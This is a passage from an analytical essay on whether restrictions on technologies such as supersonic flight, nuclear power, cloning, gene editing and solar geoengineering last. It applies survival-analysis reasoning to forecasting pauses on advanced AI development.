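In February 2025 Boom flew a test aircraft faster than sound without a sonic boom reaching the ground. The technique, called Mach cutoff, works because sound travels at about 340 metres per second near the ground but only about 295 in the cold air where airliners cruise. As a shock wave descends into warmer air, it bends upwards. If the aircraft is flying slower than the speed of sound at ground level, the wave turns back before it reaches the ground. In still air, the speed limit for such a flight is therefore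 340/295, or about 1.15, times the speed of sound at cruising height. Winds can raise or lower this limit.

In June 2025, President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban by 3 December. The agency missed the deadline and published its proposal on 2 July 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* reports that the House of Representatives passed a bill with the same aim by voice vote in March 2026, and a Senate committee approved its own version in July. CNN reports that the FAA aims to finish the new standards by mid-2027, so the ban remains in force.

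The repeal is also narrower than it sounds. The proposed rule would allow no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot of extra pressure on the ground, whereas Concorde's boom produced about 2. Aircraft would in practice need Mach cutoff, because the FAA does not propose to allow the softer booms that NASA is studying. At 1.15 times the speed of sound, a flight over land would take about a quarter less time than in an ordinary jet cruising at 0.85, while supersonic travel is supposed to halve the time. The restriction would soon end if the restricted technology is defined as "supersonic flight", but not if it is defined as "booms over American homes".

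New rules alone would not provide an aircraft. The FAA does not expect this rule by itself to bring in an application to certify one, since it has yet to set noise limits for take-off and landing. United Airlines' chief executive, Scott Kirby, says of Boom's 2029 target that "it's going to take longer", according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *Supersonic Airliner In Doubt As Company Shifts to Powering AI Data Centers* (2026). Boom is building a factory for gas turbines to power data centres, and plans to make 50 a year by 2029. In November 2026 it first ran the core meant for both the turbine and the airliner's engine, according to *Boom Supersonic Fires Prototype Engine Core for First Time* (Ryan, 2026). If the ban ends in 2027 and there is still no supersonic airliner ten years later, that will be good evidence that money was always the larger obstacle.

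### Nuclear power

AI Impacts dates the restraint of nuclear power from three events: the cancellation of a plant at Bodega Bay in California in 1964, an Italian referendum in 1987, and Germany's decision in 2011 to close its reactors. It attributes the restraint to warning shots such as Fukushima, political decisions, and local protests that grew into national movements. However, these countries restricted different things, and cost mattered much more in some than in others.

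The United States is the weakest example of restraint. The Bodega Bay site was close to the San Andreas fault, and utilities later ordered dozens of reactors elsewhere. They placed their last orders of that era in 1978, the year before the accident at Three Mile Island, and eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. Electricity demand had slowed and interest rates had risen, so the accident cannot be the main reason for the collapse in orders. The United States has never had a national ban on reactors. Two new ones at the Vogtle plant in Georgia started up in 2023 and 2024, years late and at a cost of about $35 billion, more than twice the original estimate.

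Some of that cost came from safety rules, however, and rules written because the public is afraid are a form of restraint. A forecaster who attributes the American case to cost alone would miss this. But safety rules also address real hazards, and nobody has separated the necessary part of the cost from the rest in a way that both sides accept.

Countries that closed working plants give much clearer evidence, because the cost of building a reactor cannot explain a decision to shut one that is already built. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, and Italy shut its last reactor in 1990. A later government planned to build new ones, but more than 90 per cent of voters rejected the plan in June 2011, three months after the Fukushima disaster. In 2025 the Italian cabinet approved a bill to bring nuclear power back, but the country still has no working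 power reactor.

Germany passed a law to phase out nuclear power in 2002, extended the life of its reactors in 2010, and reversed the extension within months of Fukushima. It closed the last three reactors in April 2023, during an energy crisis, when their electricity was unusually valuable. The decision was plainly restraint, but it may be hard to undo because the owners are dismantling the plants. A German government that changed its mind would probably have to pay for new ones.

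Sweden shows that a decision to abandon a technology may have little effect at first. Its voters chose in 1980 to phase out nuclear power, and parliament set 2010 as the deadline. Six reactors were running then, and the plan allowed the country to finish six more, so it had twelve by 1985. Sweden has since closed the six that were running in 1980, four of them largely because they were losing money. The six that opened after the vote are still in use. Parliament dropped the phase-out in 2010 and in 2025 approved state aid for new reactors.

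Other recent reversals are just as partial. Belgium's parliament voted on 15 May 2025 to repeal a 2003 phase-out law, but two more Belgian reactors closed that autumn, leaving two of the original seven. Taiwan shut its last reactor on 17 May 2025. Japan stopped its whole fleet after Fukushima, began restarting it in 2015, and in January 2026 restarted a reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the world's largest nuclear plant. Governments are clearly friendlier to nuclear power than they were ten years ago, but so far they have mostly kept or restarted old reactors, which is little evidence of whether new ones can pay for themselves.

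### Human cloning and heritable gene editing

Heritable gene editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that the resulting child can pass the change on. It belongs with reproductive cloning because the objections are similar and the same laws often cover both. China's criminal code, for example, has banned implanting cloned or edited human embryos since 2021.

The early restrictions were patchy. President Clinton's 1997 moratorium applied only to federal funding. A European convention that year prohibited heritable genetic changes, and a 1998 protocol to it prohibited cloning human beings, but both bind only the countries that ratified them. The United States has no federal law that forbids reproductive cloning outright. Since December 2015, Congress has used a clause in its spending bills to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial that would start a pregnancy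 with a genetically edited embryo.

Some people did want clones. Karpf describes a 2001 *WIRED* article about a wealthy father who hoped to clone his dead son and the would-be cloners competing to help him. One executive told the magazine that human cloning was "too bloody easy". His company shut down in 2003 after losing a patent dispute. Clonaid, a company linked to a religious movement that believes in alien visitors, announced a cloned baby in December 2002 but never presented a child for testing.

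Cloning was very hard. Dolly took 277 attempts, and scientists did not clone a monkey by the same method until a Chinese team announced two macaques in 2018. To produce those two, the team put 79 embryos made from fetal cells into 21 females. When it used cells from adult monkeys, as cloning a living adult would require, it put 181 embryos into 42 females, and the only two infants born alive soon died. The macaques weaken Jaenisch's argument that cloning faces a fundamental biological problem, but no respectable clinic would offer women odds like these, even if human cloning were legal.

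Restraint may have helped keep the odds so poor. Karpf points out that a university team would have had to deceive its ethics board, and that every member would have risked their career. Without such obstacles, more researchers might have practised on human embryos, and the technique might have improved. We can't know by how much, so the effects of law are hard to separate from those of technical difficulty.

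The Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui broke the restriction on gene editing. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited in an attempt to protect them from HIV. A third edited child was born the following year, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison. The edits did not match the natural mutation he had tried to copy, but a small team had taken edited embryos to birth, so technical difficulty can't explain why no other scientist is known to have done the same since. Restraint is a better explanation here than it is for cloning. Another explanation is that most couples who carry a serious genetic disease can already have a healthy child by screening their embryos and choosing an unaffected one.

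The restriction has always applied mainly to pregnancy rather than to laboratory work. In 2015, Chinese scientists reported editing human embryos that could not develop into babies. In June 2026, another group's edits to single-cell human embryos led some scientists to fear that the work would "open the floodgates", as Tangermann (2026) reports in *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"*. Since 2015, Britain has also allowed doctors to replace the faulty mitochondria in an egg or embryo with a donor's, and in 2025 doctors in Newcastle reported eight births from the procedure. Mitochondria carry a little DNA of their own, which daughters pass on to their children. If every heritable change to DNA counts as one technology, then Britain has legalised it, but most lawmakers treat mitochondrial replacement and gene editing as separate technologies.

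Companies now want to make gene-edited children acceptable. Origin Genomics, a New York startup run by Cathy Tie, hopes to show that the benefits of repairing disease-causing genes in embryos outweigh the risks. Stein (2026) reported in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* that the company was testing its method on cells that September. It is still far from a pregnancy, but it is trying to remove the safety objection, which many scientists have given as their main reason for waiting. If it succeeds, the next few years will test restraint better than the last thirty did.

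### Solar geoengineering

The usual proposal for solar geoengineering is to reflect some sunlight back into space with particles in the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts dates the restraint from either 1974, when the idea was first proposed, or 2006, when it says scientists broke the taboo on discussing it. The second date refers to an essay by the Nobel-winning chemist Paul Crutzen. That date makes sense if people can only turn down an option they take seriously, although it is odd to date restraint from the moment a taboo weakened.

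Most of the restraint on geoengineering has been informal. In 2010 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity asked governments not to allow geoengineering that might affect biodiversity, except in small studies, until there was adequate science and control. The decision is not binding, and the United States never joined the convention. Mexico announced a ban in January 2023 after an American startup, Make Sunsets, released balloons there carrying a little sulphur dioxide. Florida made geoengineering a crime in 2025.

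Opposition to geoengineering has stopped even an equipment test. A Harvard team wanted to release a kilogram or two of mineral dust from a balloon and measure how it behaved. In 2021 it planned a flight in northern Sweden to test the balloon and its equipment without releasing any dust. The Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, and environmental groups objected, and the team called off the flight. Harvard ended the project in 2024. Jessica Wan, a climate scientist quoted by O'Callaghan (2026) in *'It's extremely controversial'*, says geoengineering has long been "pretty taboo" because people have typically seen it as a way to discourage cuts in emissions.

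Cost is a poor explanation, since published estimates for the early years of a programme are only a few billion dollars a year. Technical difficulty explains more. No existing aircraft can carry heavy loads of particles to the height where they would work best, and designing and building a fleet would take years. Even if every government had approved the idea in 2020, nobody could have been cooling the planet on a large scale by 2026. But nobody has asked engineers to design a fleet, so the lack of aircraft is itself a result of restraint, or at least indecision.

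The difference between restraint and indecision matters more for this case than for the others. Kushnir (2026), in *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement*, observes that the world has not decided whether to use the technology. If so, AI Impacts may be crediting governments with restraint when few of them have wanted to use it. As with challenge trials, its estimate counts benefits to everyone, but any government that went first would also be blamed for the next drought. Restraint did, however, stop scientists who wanted to run experiments.

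Stardust, a US-Israeli company, has raised $75 million in private money to develop reflective particles that it hopes to sell to governments, according to Young (2026) in *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*. In October, Daily Tribune's *Chilling effect* (2026) still described the company's technology as untested and reported scientists' worries about disrupted weather and the profit motive. A British government agency has also committed about £57 million to research, some of it outdoors. The taboo on research is clearly weakening, but the restraint on deployment remains untested because no government has yet wanted to go ahead.

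### Verdicts after 5, 20 and 50 years

After five years, in 1978, the supersonic ban was working over land, and the technology still seemed to have a future because Concorde had just begun flying to New York. After 20 years, in 1993, Concorde was still flying but nobody was building a successor. After 50 years, in 2023, no supersonic airliner was flying anywhere and the ban was still in force. The FAA proposed to repeal the ban three years later, although an observer in 2023 could reasonably have called it one of the most successful restrictions in the history of technology.

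Whether the moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments succeeded depends less on the year in which it is judged than on what Berg's group was trying to achieve. The group asked for a delay until the risks could be assessed, and they got one, so the moratorium succeeded as a pause. By 1979 scientists were doing most of the experiments that they had put off, and by 1994 the techniques supported a large industry. A determinist looking back after 50 years, in 2024, could count the moratorium as a restriction that failed almost at once, but that would wrongly treat it as a ban.

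For nuclear power, the answer depends on the country as well as the year. Five years after Sweden decided on a phase-out, the policy looked like a fraud because the number of reactors had doubled. After 20 years, in 2000, Sweden had closed just one. By the fiftieth anniversary in 2030, it may be building reactors again. Italy's exit looked complete after five years and after 20, but two years later the government was planning a return, and two years after that voters stopped it. If the American case starts at Bodega Bay in 1964, restraint would have seemed negligible in 1969. By 1984 there had been no new orders for six years. In 2014, after 50 years, about 100 reactors were running, so an observer still could not have said that the United States had given up nuclear power.

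No human had been cloned after five years, in 2002, or after 20, in 2017. If cloning and gene editing count as one technology, the restriction had held everywhere for those 20 years, but He Jiankui's announcement in 2018 showed that it had been broken. If they count as two, the restriction on cloning still holds, and one person is known to have broken the restriction on editing. Neither can be judged over 50 years until 2047.

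Solar geoengineering reaches the fifty-year mark only if the count starts in 1974. Few people took the idea seriously for most of that time, so there was little to restrain, and the long record is less impressive than it looks. If the count starts in 2006, the twenty-year mark falls in 2026. Nobody has yet cooled the planet on purpose, but researchers and investors are much less reluctant to try than they were at the five-year mark in 2011.

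The table gives a start and an end for each restriction. The final column shows the level of confidence that restraint, rather than high cost, technical difficulty or weak demand, explains why people used the technology less or later than they could have. These ratings are judgements, and others could reasonably rate several of them a step higher or lower.

| Case | Start date | Scope | End date | Main cause | Confidence that restraint explains the gap |
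|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | July 1974 | Two kinds of experiment, by voluntary agreement worldwide | February 1975 for most work | Scientists' fear of new diseases | High |
| Supersonic flight over land | 1973 | Civil flights faster than sound over the United States, except authorised tests | Still in force; repeal proposed in 2026 | Noise for the ban, cost for the lack of airliners | High for the lack of booms, low for the lack of airliners |
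| Nuclear power, United States | 1964 or 1978 | New plants; no national ban | 2012, when regulators licensed the new Vogtle reactors | Cost, partly from safety rules | Low |
| Nuclear power, Sweden | 1980 | All reactors, by 2010 | 2010, when parliament dropped the phase-out | Public opposition, then weak profits | Moderate for the first two closures, low for the next four |
| Nuclear power, Italy | 1987 | All reactors | Still without reactors; cabinet approved a bill for their return in 2025 | Public opposition after Chernobyl and Fukushima | High for the closures, moderate since |
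| Nuclear power, Germany | 2002, renewed in 2011 | All reactors | Still in force; last reactors closed in 2023 | Public opposition, strengthened by Fukushima | High |
| Human reproductive cloning | 1997 | Public funding in the United States; births in many other countries | Still in force | Technical difficulty and ethical objections together | Low to moderate |
| Heritable gene editing | 1997 in Europe, 2015 in the United States | Pregnancies, and in some countries research | Still in force; breached in 2018 | Safety and ethical objections | Low before 2015, moderate to high since 2018 |
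| Solar geoengineering | 1974 or 2006 | Outdoor experiments and deployment, mostly by informal pressure | Still in force for deployment; weakening for research | Opposition from scientists and environmental groups | High for experiments, low to moderate for deployment |

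## Choosing the time window

Six of the nine restrictions in that table are still in force. People who believe in inevitability say that the restricted technology will come eventually, while their opponents say that the restriction has held so far. Both can be right about the same restriction, but a forecaster can't get a probability from either statement.

### Why neither slogan can fail

A claim that something will happen eventually, like Bostrom's completion conjecture, has no date, so no finite record can refute it, whereas a dated claim can be shown wrong once the date passes. Fisher and Severini recount that the historian Henry Adams, working from the growth of coal mining, expected technological progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Progress is fast at the moment but not infinite, so Adams was wrong.

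"It has held so far" can't fail either, because it only describes the past. A ban that will last for ever and a ban that will collapse next spring have the same history up to today. To say anything about the future, a forecaster needs the hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that a restriction still in force will end. If the hazard rate is constant at *h* a year, the chance that a restriction lasts at least *t* years is

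e^(−h × t)

This shrinks towards zero as *t* grows, however small *h* is. Even with a constant hazard of one in ten thousand a year, a restriction is certain to end eventually, although the average wait would be ten thousand years.

A restriction can last for ever only if its hazard keeps falling, and falls fast enough. Suppose that the hazard starts at 2.5 per cent a year and halves every twenty years. It then adds up to about 0.72 over all future time, so the chance that the restriction never ends is e^(−0.72), or 49 per cent. With a constant hazard of 2.5 per cent, that chance is zero. Yet the two kinds of restriction would be hard to tell apart at first, since 81 per cent of the first kind and 78 per cent of the second would survive ten years. Arguments about permanence therefore depend on the hazard in the distant future, for which nobody has data.

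### Restrictions that have not ended yet

A forecaster can still estimate the hazard over the observed period, but must decide how to handle censored cases, whose final outcomes are unknown because they are still running when observation ends. Medical researchers often face this problem because some patients are still alive when a study closes. *Survival Analysis Part I*, an introduction to the statistics they use, describes methods that keep such patients in the calculation for as long as the researchers followed them.

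In an invented list of 12 restrictions, five have ended after a combined 60 years in force, and seven are still running after a combined 140 years. The better way to estimate how long restrictions last is to divide the number of endings by the total time in force. Five endings in 200 restriction-years give a hazard of 2.5 per cent a year, and an average life of 40 years if that hazard is constant. A forecaster who leaves out the seven because their outcome is unknown will conclude that restrictions last 12 years on average, while counting the seven as successes leads to the conclusion that 58 per cent of restrictions are permanent.

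At that rate, about 78 per cent of restrictions last 10 years, 29 per cent last 50 years and 8 per cent last 100. The same 12 cases and the same arithmetic can therefore be used to argue that most bans work, by citing the ten-year figure, or that nearly all fail, by citing the hundred-year figure. Half the restrictions have ended after about 28 years, so people who think in electoral terms will tend to disagree with people who think in centuries.

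With only five endings, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the hazard runs from 0.8 to 5.8 per cent a year, so the share of restrictions that last 50 years could be anywhere between 5 and 67 per cent. The calculation also assumes that the hazard stays constant as a restriction ages. It may well change, since the opponents of a law are often most active soon after it passes. The total number of restriction-years can hide this problem, because 200 bans observed for only their first year would provide 200 restriction-years but no evidence about a ban's fortieth year.

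A Kaplan–Meier curve estimates the share of restrictions that last beyond each age, without assuming a constant hazard. The curve starts at 100 per cent and stays level until a restriction ends, then drops by 1/n of its current height, where n is the number of restrictions that observers had followed to that age, including the one that ended. A censored restriction counts towards n until observers stop following it, and its removal doesn't lower the curve. As *Methods to Analyse Time-to-Event Data* explains, the steps occur when restrictions end, so nobody has to choose the intervals in advance.

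### The nine restrictions in the table

There are enough real cases to plot a short curve. The calculation below uses the earlier start date where the table gives two, treats the restriction on gene editing as still in force, and counts time only up to 2026.

| Years in force | Restriction that ended | Restrictions followed to that age | Estimated share lasting longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Recombinant DNA moratorium | 9 | 89% |
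| 30 | Swedish nuclear phase-out | 5 | 71% |
| 48 | Restraint on American reactors | 3 | 47% |

Only five cases remain after 30 years, because the German phase-out and the restrictions on cloning and gene editing are more recent. By 48 years there are three, so the end of one lowers the curve by 24 percentage points. That case, the American one, is also the most doubtful ending, since high costs did more than restraint to stop American reactors. Without it, the curve at 50 years is at 66 per cent instead of 47.

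The ban on supersonic flight over land is the oldest of the nine restrictions. If it ends in 2027, the curve will drop to zero at 54 years, because no other case will have reached that age. The drop would reflect the lack of older cases in the list, not a limit on how long restrictions can last.

*Survival Analysis Part I* states the assumption that censored patients have the same prospects as those whom researchers continue to follow. This is plainly false for restrictions still in force. The American aviation regulator has already proposed repealing the supersonic ban, and the Italian cabinet has approved a bill to bring back nuclear reactors, but no government is preparing to legalise cloning babies. A forecaster who knows this should not assume that all current restrictions are equally likely to last.

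How the cases are coded matters as much as the method. The dates used above give three endings in about 305 restriction-years, or 1.0 per cent a year. But one could equally use the later start dates, count He Jiankui's edited babies as the end of the restriction on gene editing, and treat Germany's 2010 extension of its reactors as the end of its first phase-out. That gives five endings in about 232 restriction-years, or 2.2 per cent a year. Together, the confidence intervals of the two versions run from 0.2 to 5 per cent a year, so the chance of a restriction lasting 50 years could be anywhere from 8 to 90 per cent.

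Even that range is too narrow, because these well-known cases are not a random sample and are not independent of one another. The Fukushima disaster, for example, influenced both Italian voters and the German government. The nine cases show that some restrictions last more than a few years, but a forecaster cannot tell from them whether the next restriction has a one-in-ten or a nine-in-ten chance of lasting half a century.

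### Thirty years without a cloned child

A single case can still be informative if we ask how likely its history would have been under different assumptions. This approach can check Barnett and colleagues' view that one generation without human cloning is too short a test. The table shows the chance that an event does not occur over various periods, for several constant hazard rates.

| Yearly hazard | 10 years | 30 years | 50 years | 100 years |
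|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 97% | 95% | 90% |
| 1% | 90% | 74% | 61% | 37% |
| 2.5% | 78% | 47% | 29% | 8% |
| 5% | 61% | 22% | 8% | under 1% |
| 10% | 37% | 5% | under 1% | under 1% |

About thirty years have passed since Dolly the sheep was cloned. If the pressure to clone people had produced a 10 per cent chance of a cloned child each year, the probability of having none by now would be only 0.05. At 1 per cent a year, it would be 0.74. Someone who began by thinking these two annual chances equally likely should now consider the lower one about fifteen times as likely as the higher, so even one generation provides a good deal of evidence.

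The same thirty years provide almost no evidence for distinguishing weak pressure from none. An annual hazard of 1 per cent gives a 0.74 probability of no cloning in that time, and a hazard of 0.1 per cent gives 0.97, which is not much higher. The history of cloning is therefore evidence against the view that somebody was bound to do it soon, but not against the view that somebody will do it eventually.

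If the claim is that demand overcomes obstacles, it is reasonable to start counting in 1996, because strong demand for clones would also have funded the research needed to make cloning practicable. One could instead start in 2018, when scientists first cloned a monkey by Dolly's method, if human cloning became practicable only then. The quiet period would then be eight years long. At 10 per cent a year, eight quiet years have a probability of 0.45, so they would be hardly any evidence.

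A better reply, from Barnett and colleagues, is that cloning's competitive benefits would arrive slowly. A government that cloned its best physicists tomorrow would get no physics from the clones for twenty-five years. On this view, the hazard is low now because hardly anyone gains by going first, and it will rise as the gains come closer.

If the hazard began at zero in 1996 and rose by a tenth of a percentage point each year, it would now be 3 per cent. The chance of having seen no cloned child so far would be 64 per cent, close to the 74 per cent for a constant hazard of 1 per cent. After a century, however, that chance would be below 1 per cent with the rising hazard and 37 per cent with the constant one. Thirty years without a cloned child are therefore compatible with a restriction that is almost sure to fail by 2096.

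The reply is coherent, but it makes cloning a poor test for either side. If cloning offers no quick, overwhelming advantage, its absence cannot refute Barnett and colleagues' narrower claim, whether after thirty years or three hundred. The dispute is then about whether cloning belongs in the reference class, more than about the length of the wait. If the reply is right, governments or companies should also show growing interest in cloning as its benefits come nearer. If there is no sign of that by 2050, those who believe the hazard is rising will need to explain why.

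Barnett and colleagues wait less time before counting a restriction as a failure. They accept the five-year collapse of American controls on encryption as evidence straight away. This is reasonable in itself, because the outcome is known once a restriction ends, whereas a ban still in force is censored, meaning its final outcome is not yet known. But if a restriction can count as a failure at any age and never as a success, every case counted will be a failure. Dividing the number of failures by the total restriction-years prevents this, because the total includes the years that current bans have lasted.

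Hazards can also fall with time, or appear to. *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014* (2014) forecasts coups and similar events using a split-population model, which allows for the possibility that some countries are "cured", meaning no longer at risk of a coup. Nobody can directly observe whether a country is cured, but we should be more confident of it 240 months after the country's last coup than 24 months after.

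Restrictions may also be a mixed population. Suppose half of them cover technologies that nobody will ever want badly enough to end the restriction, and the other half have a 5 per cent chance of ending each year. If a restriction lasts 30 years, the probability that it is permanent rises from 50 to 82 per cent. Its survival is therefore some evidence of permanence, but the resulting probability depends on the starting one. Someone who started at 1 per cent would reach only 4 per cent, and someone who started at zero would stay there. This is why two sides can watch the same ban for a generation without moving closer to agreement.

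### Which clock to use

All these calculations count calendar years, but there are other ways to measure how much testing a technology or a restriction has had, and the choice can change a forecast severalfold. For example, in 2021 Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, asked what someone should expect if they knew only that researchers had been trying to build artificial general intelligence since 1956 and had not yet succeeded.

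A traditional answer is Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession, which gives the next trial a 1/(n + 2) chance of success after *n* trials without one. After 65 years without artificial general intelligence, the rule gives it about a 20 per cent chance of arriving by 2036. The rule also gives a ban that has lasted thirty years a roughly even chance of lasting another thirty. Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, objects that the rule gives the first year a 50 per cent chance of success, which is absurd for a hard technology. Starting from 1 in 300 instead gives a 4 per cent chance by 2036.

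Davidson's central estimate rose to 8 per cent when he counted researcher-years instead of calendar years, and to 15 per cent when he counted the computing power used to train the largest systems. In these two versions, according to Epoch AI's *grokking semi informative priors*, a trial is a 1 per cent increase in the total so far. If the total grows by 11 per cent a year, each calendar year contains about ten trials, so a fast-growing field goes through many trials between 2021 and 2036. The percentages are now out of date, since they deliberately ignored what AI systems could do. But all three calculations used the same record of failure, and the highest estimate was nearly four times the lowest.

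For restricted technologies, measuring time in researcher-years can make a long period without results look very short. Suppose a thousand scientists would work on human cloning if it were legal and respectable, but only ten do. Thirty calendar years then contain 300 researcher-years, which the larger field would complete in less than four months. A forecaster estimating how hard cloning is should therefore count researcher-years and conclude that people have barely tried. Calendar years are the right measure for judging whether the bans work, because the bans are meant to keep the other 990 scientists away. If a government is about to lift a ban, the number of calendar years without results is a bad guide to how soon the technology will follow.

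Restrictions between rivals have their own timescale, which is how long a country that cheated would need to gain a decisive advantage. The economist Li Gan models this in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) for an agreement between two countries to pause the development of advanced AI. In the main example, the lagging country is six months behind but would need twelve months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. Catching up takes longer than the original lag because about four-fifths of the lagging country's initial progress comes from copying the leader, and there is less left to copy as it gets closer.

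During the pause neither country trains stronger models, but both keep installing chips, and computing power doubles every six months. A secret attempt to catch up would therefore go faster the later it began. An attempt begun in month 24 would take 5.74 months instead of 12. The less time the other country has to discover the cheating and respond, the more it must spend on monitoring to deter an attempt. In the example, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth once the catch-up time drops below 6.89 months, 18.9 months into the pause. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until month 31.8, and if it cost twice as much, the two countries could not sustain an agreement at all.

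These figures come from an illustrative scenario and shouldn't be used as estimates, but they show how a perfect record can mislead. After eighteen months in which neither side cheated, an observer going by elapsed time would see a successful agreement and might expect it to last another eighteen. In Gan's model, it has less than one month left. The hazard has been rising all along for a reason unrelated to either party's behavior.

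Cloning is at the other extreme, and the argument that one generation is too short makes most sense as a claim about how long the advantage takes to arrive. If it takes a generation, thirty years amount to little more than one trial. Suppose that each generation of 28 years has a 50 per cent chance of producing a cloned child. A generation without one would then be unsurprising. But those odds work out at about 2.5 per cent a year, which gives a new ban a 78 per cent chance of lasting a decade. The long delay weakens the evidence that cloning can be resisted for ever, but it also makes a ban fairly likely to last through the next few parliaments.

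### When a finite delay is worth having

Anyone who accepts that a technology will arrive still has to decide whether later would be better. Later is clearly better if the technology does steady harm, because arrival in 2060 instead of 2030 spares people thirty years of that harm, even if arrival is certain. If the danger is a single catastrophe on arrival, a delay gives people more years before it, but makes the catastrophe less likely only if someone uses the time to reduce the risk.

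Grace lists several things that could improve if dangerous AI arrived even one or two years later. Safety research would continue, relations between governments might thaw, and public opinion can shift very quickly, as it did at the start of the pandemic in February 2020. A one-year delay also puts eight billion person-years before the technology arrives instead of after, and only a tiny part of that time has to go to something useful. Grace also doubts that a year or two is the most anyone could get, because regulation and public distaste often slow things down for much longer.

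How much delay is enough depends on how fast the preparations go. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) works through a scenario in which a regulator limits the monthly risk of losing control of AI. Without protection, the final system would carry about 57 times the permitted risk, so safety research has to halve the risk almost six times. If a laboratory gave all its computing power to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, for a total of 17.2 months. Development at full speed takes 18 months, and the regulator can delay it by 12 months before a rival catches up, so 30 months are available. That is enough time if safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes. If it is half as productive, the work takes more than 34 months and the limit cannot be met.

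Delay can even add to the danger. Gan separates the risk of each step to a stronger system from the risk of each month spent with existing systems. A slower path has the same number of steps but more months, so it is riskier than a fast one if safety research achieves nothing in that time. Gan points out that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides, so people who call a one-year pause useless and people who call it decisive are both guessing at that number.

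Some people guess that the number is very low. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) proposes an international halt that governments would lift only when they had justified confidence that advanced AI would not cause a catastrophe, and it expects the necessary research to take years or decades. Twelve months would be far too short for that. But the paper still considers a short pause useful, because more people would be working on the problem and governments would be readier to act. A short pause might therefore give them time to arrange a longer one.

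Waiting also has a downside if the technology would do good. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that 170,000 people die every day. At that rate, 62 million people die each year, or about 0.76 per cent of everyone alive. Bostrom supposes that AI far beyond human ability could prevent most of those deaths. On the simplest calculation, which counts only the lives of people who already exist, another year of waiting is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk of killing everybody by more than 0.76 percentage points.

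In Bostrom's own, more elaborate models, the best choice is usually to launch at once or wait less than ten years. The longest waits come when safety research is fairly slow. If it is fast, the risk soon becomes acceptable, and if it is hopeless, there is little point in waiting, unless the risk is so extreme that the best choice is never to launch. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence* expects people to quote these results as a general argument for speed. That would be a mistake, because the models leave out everyone not yet born. Bostrom notes that his 2003 work, which included future generations, found that even very long delays could in theory be best if they made human extinction less likely.

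## Judging which past cases resemble advanced AI

Advanced AI has little in common with supersonic flight or animal cloning, and a forecaster who averages every known restriction gets a rate that describes no technology in particular. Keeping only the cases that resemble AI can address this, but each added requirement leaves fewer cases and gives the forecaster another chance to choose criteria that favor a particular answer.

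Suppose, with invented figures, that people restrained ten of the 40 dangerous technologies on a list. The forecaster records whether each technology shares nine features with AI, and each feature is present in half the list. Requiring any two features leaves about ten cases, and there are 36 possible pairs. Even if no feature affected restraint, chance alone would produce about two pairs with no restrained cases and about two with at least half restrained. Advocates on either side could pick a pair that suited them and truthfully say they had kept only cases that resemble AI in two respects. Requiring five features would leave one or two cases, too few to estimate a rate of restraint.

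Forecasters can limit this freedom by stating, before they look at the outcomes, a causal reason for each feature and which way it should move the rate. For example, "anyone can copy it for almost nothing" explains why a ban on AI might fail, whereas "AI is software" only describes it. The same feature applies to a published gene sequence. The forecaster then has to apply the feature to the whole list, including the technologies that spread.

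### Technologies without close substitutes

Barnett and colleagues rely most on whether a technology has close substitutes. They argue that a country loses little by giving up nuclear energy, for example, because other fuels do much the same job. They think technologies with unique capabilities are harder to give up, and they see AI as an extreme example because a machine could in principle perform any task. In their view, a country that went without AI would quickly fall behind.

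The history of nuclear reactors gives some support to the idea that a technology is more likely to stall where it has a good substitute. American utilities, which had other good ways to generate electricity, ordered no new reactors for three decades after 1978. The US Navy kept buying them for submarines, where the usual alternative is a diesel engine that needs air. But the navy also had no electricity market to compete in and fewer local objectors to satisfy, so substitutes may not fully explain the difference.

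Solar geoengineering is evidence on the other side, because no government has tried it even though nobody knows another way to cool the planet within a year or two. Barnett and colleagues could fairly reply that it would cool every country at once and so give no advantage to whoever went first. But that means a unique capability is not enough. If the class also requires a quick, overwhelming advantage for the first user, it includes little besides nuclear weapons, and two-thirds of the countries that explored those never acquired them.

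Whether AI has a substitute depends on what a rule forbids. Barnett and colleagues compare a cleaner who has a better vacuum with a robot that cleans alone. A thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms without human cleaners, so the vacuum would be a poor substitute if a law banned the robots.

Aguirre (2024), in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, proposes a narrower restriction, a worldwide cap on the computation that goes into any one neural network. The cap would be close to that of GPT-4, which took roughly 10^25 operations to train. Aguirre argues that smaller, more specialised systems working together could supply nearly all the benefits people want. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. Developers have since far exceeded the cap. A freeze now would therefore leave people with much better substitutes for more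 advanced AI than a freeze in 2024 would have, though investors have also seen from recent progress what the next step might be worth.

### The printing press, British machinery and encryption

Barnett and colleagues cite three failed controls, which should be the best evidence that people cannot hold back technologies with unique capabilities. Each control did fail in some sense, but calling them all failures leaves out the effects they had.

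Catholic censorship did not stop Protestantism, but authors on the Church's list of forbidden books appeared in print less often. *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy* (Blasutto and de la Croix, 2023) studies books by members of Italian universities and academies. It argues that censorship made new ideas harder to find and also reduced the number of people who chose to develop forbidden ones. If so, censors who could not contain an existing heresy may still have prevented some new ideas from appearing.

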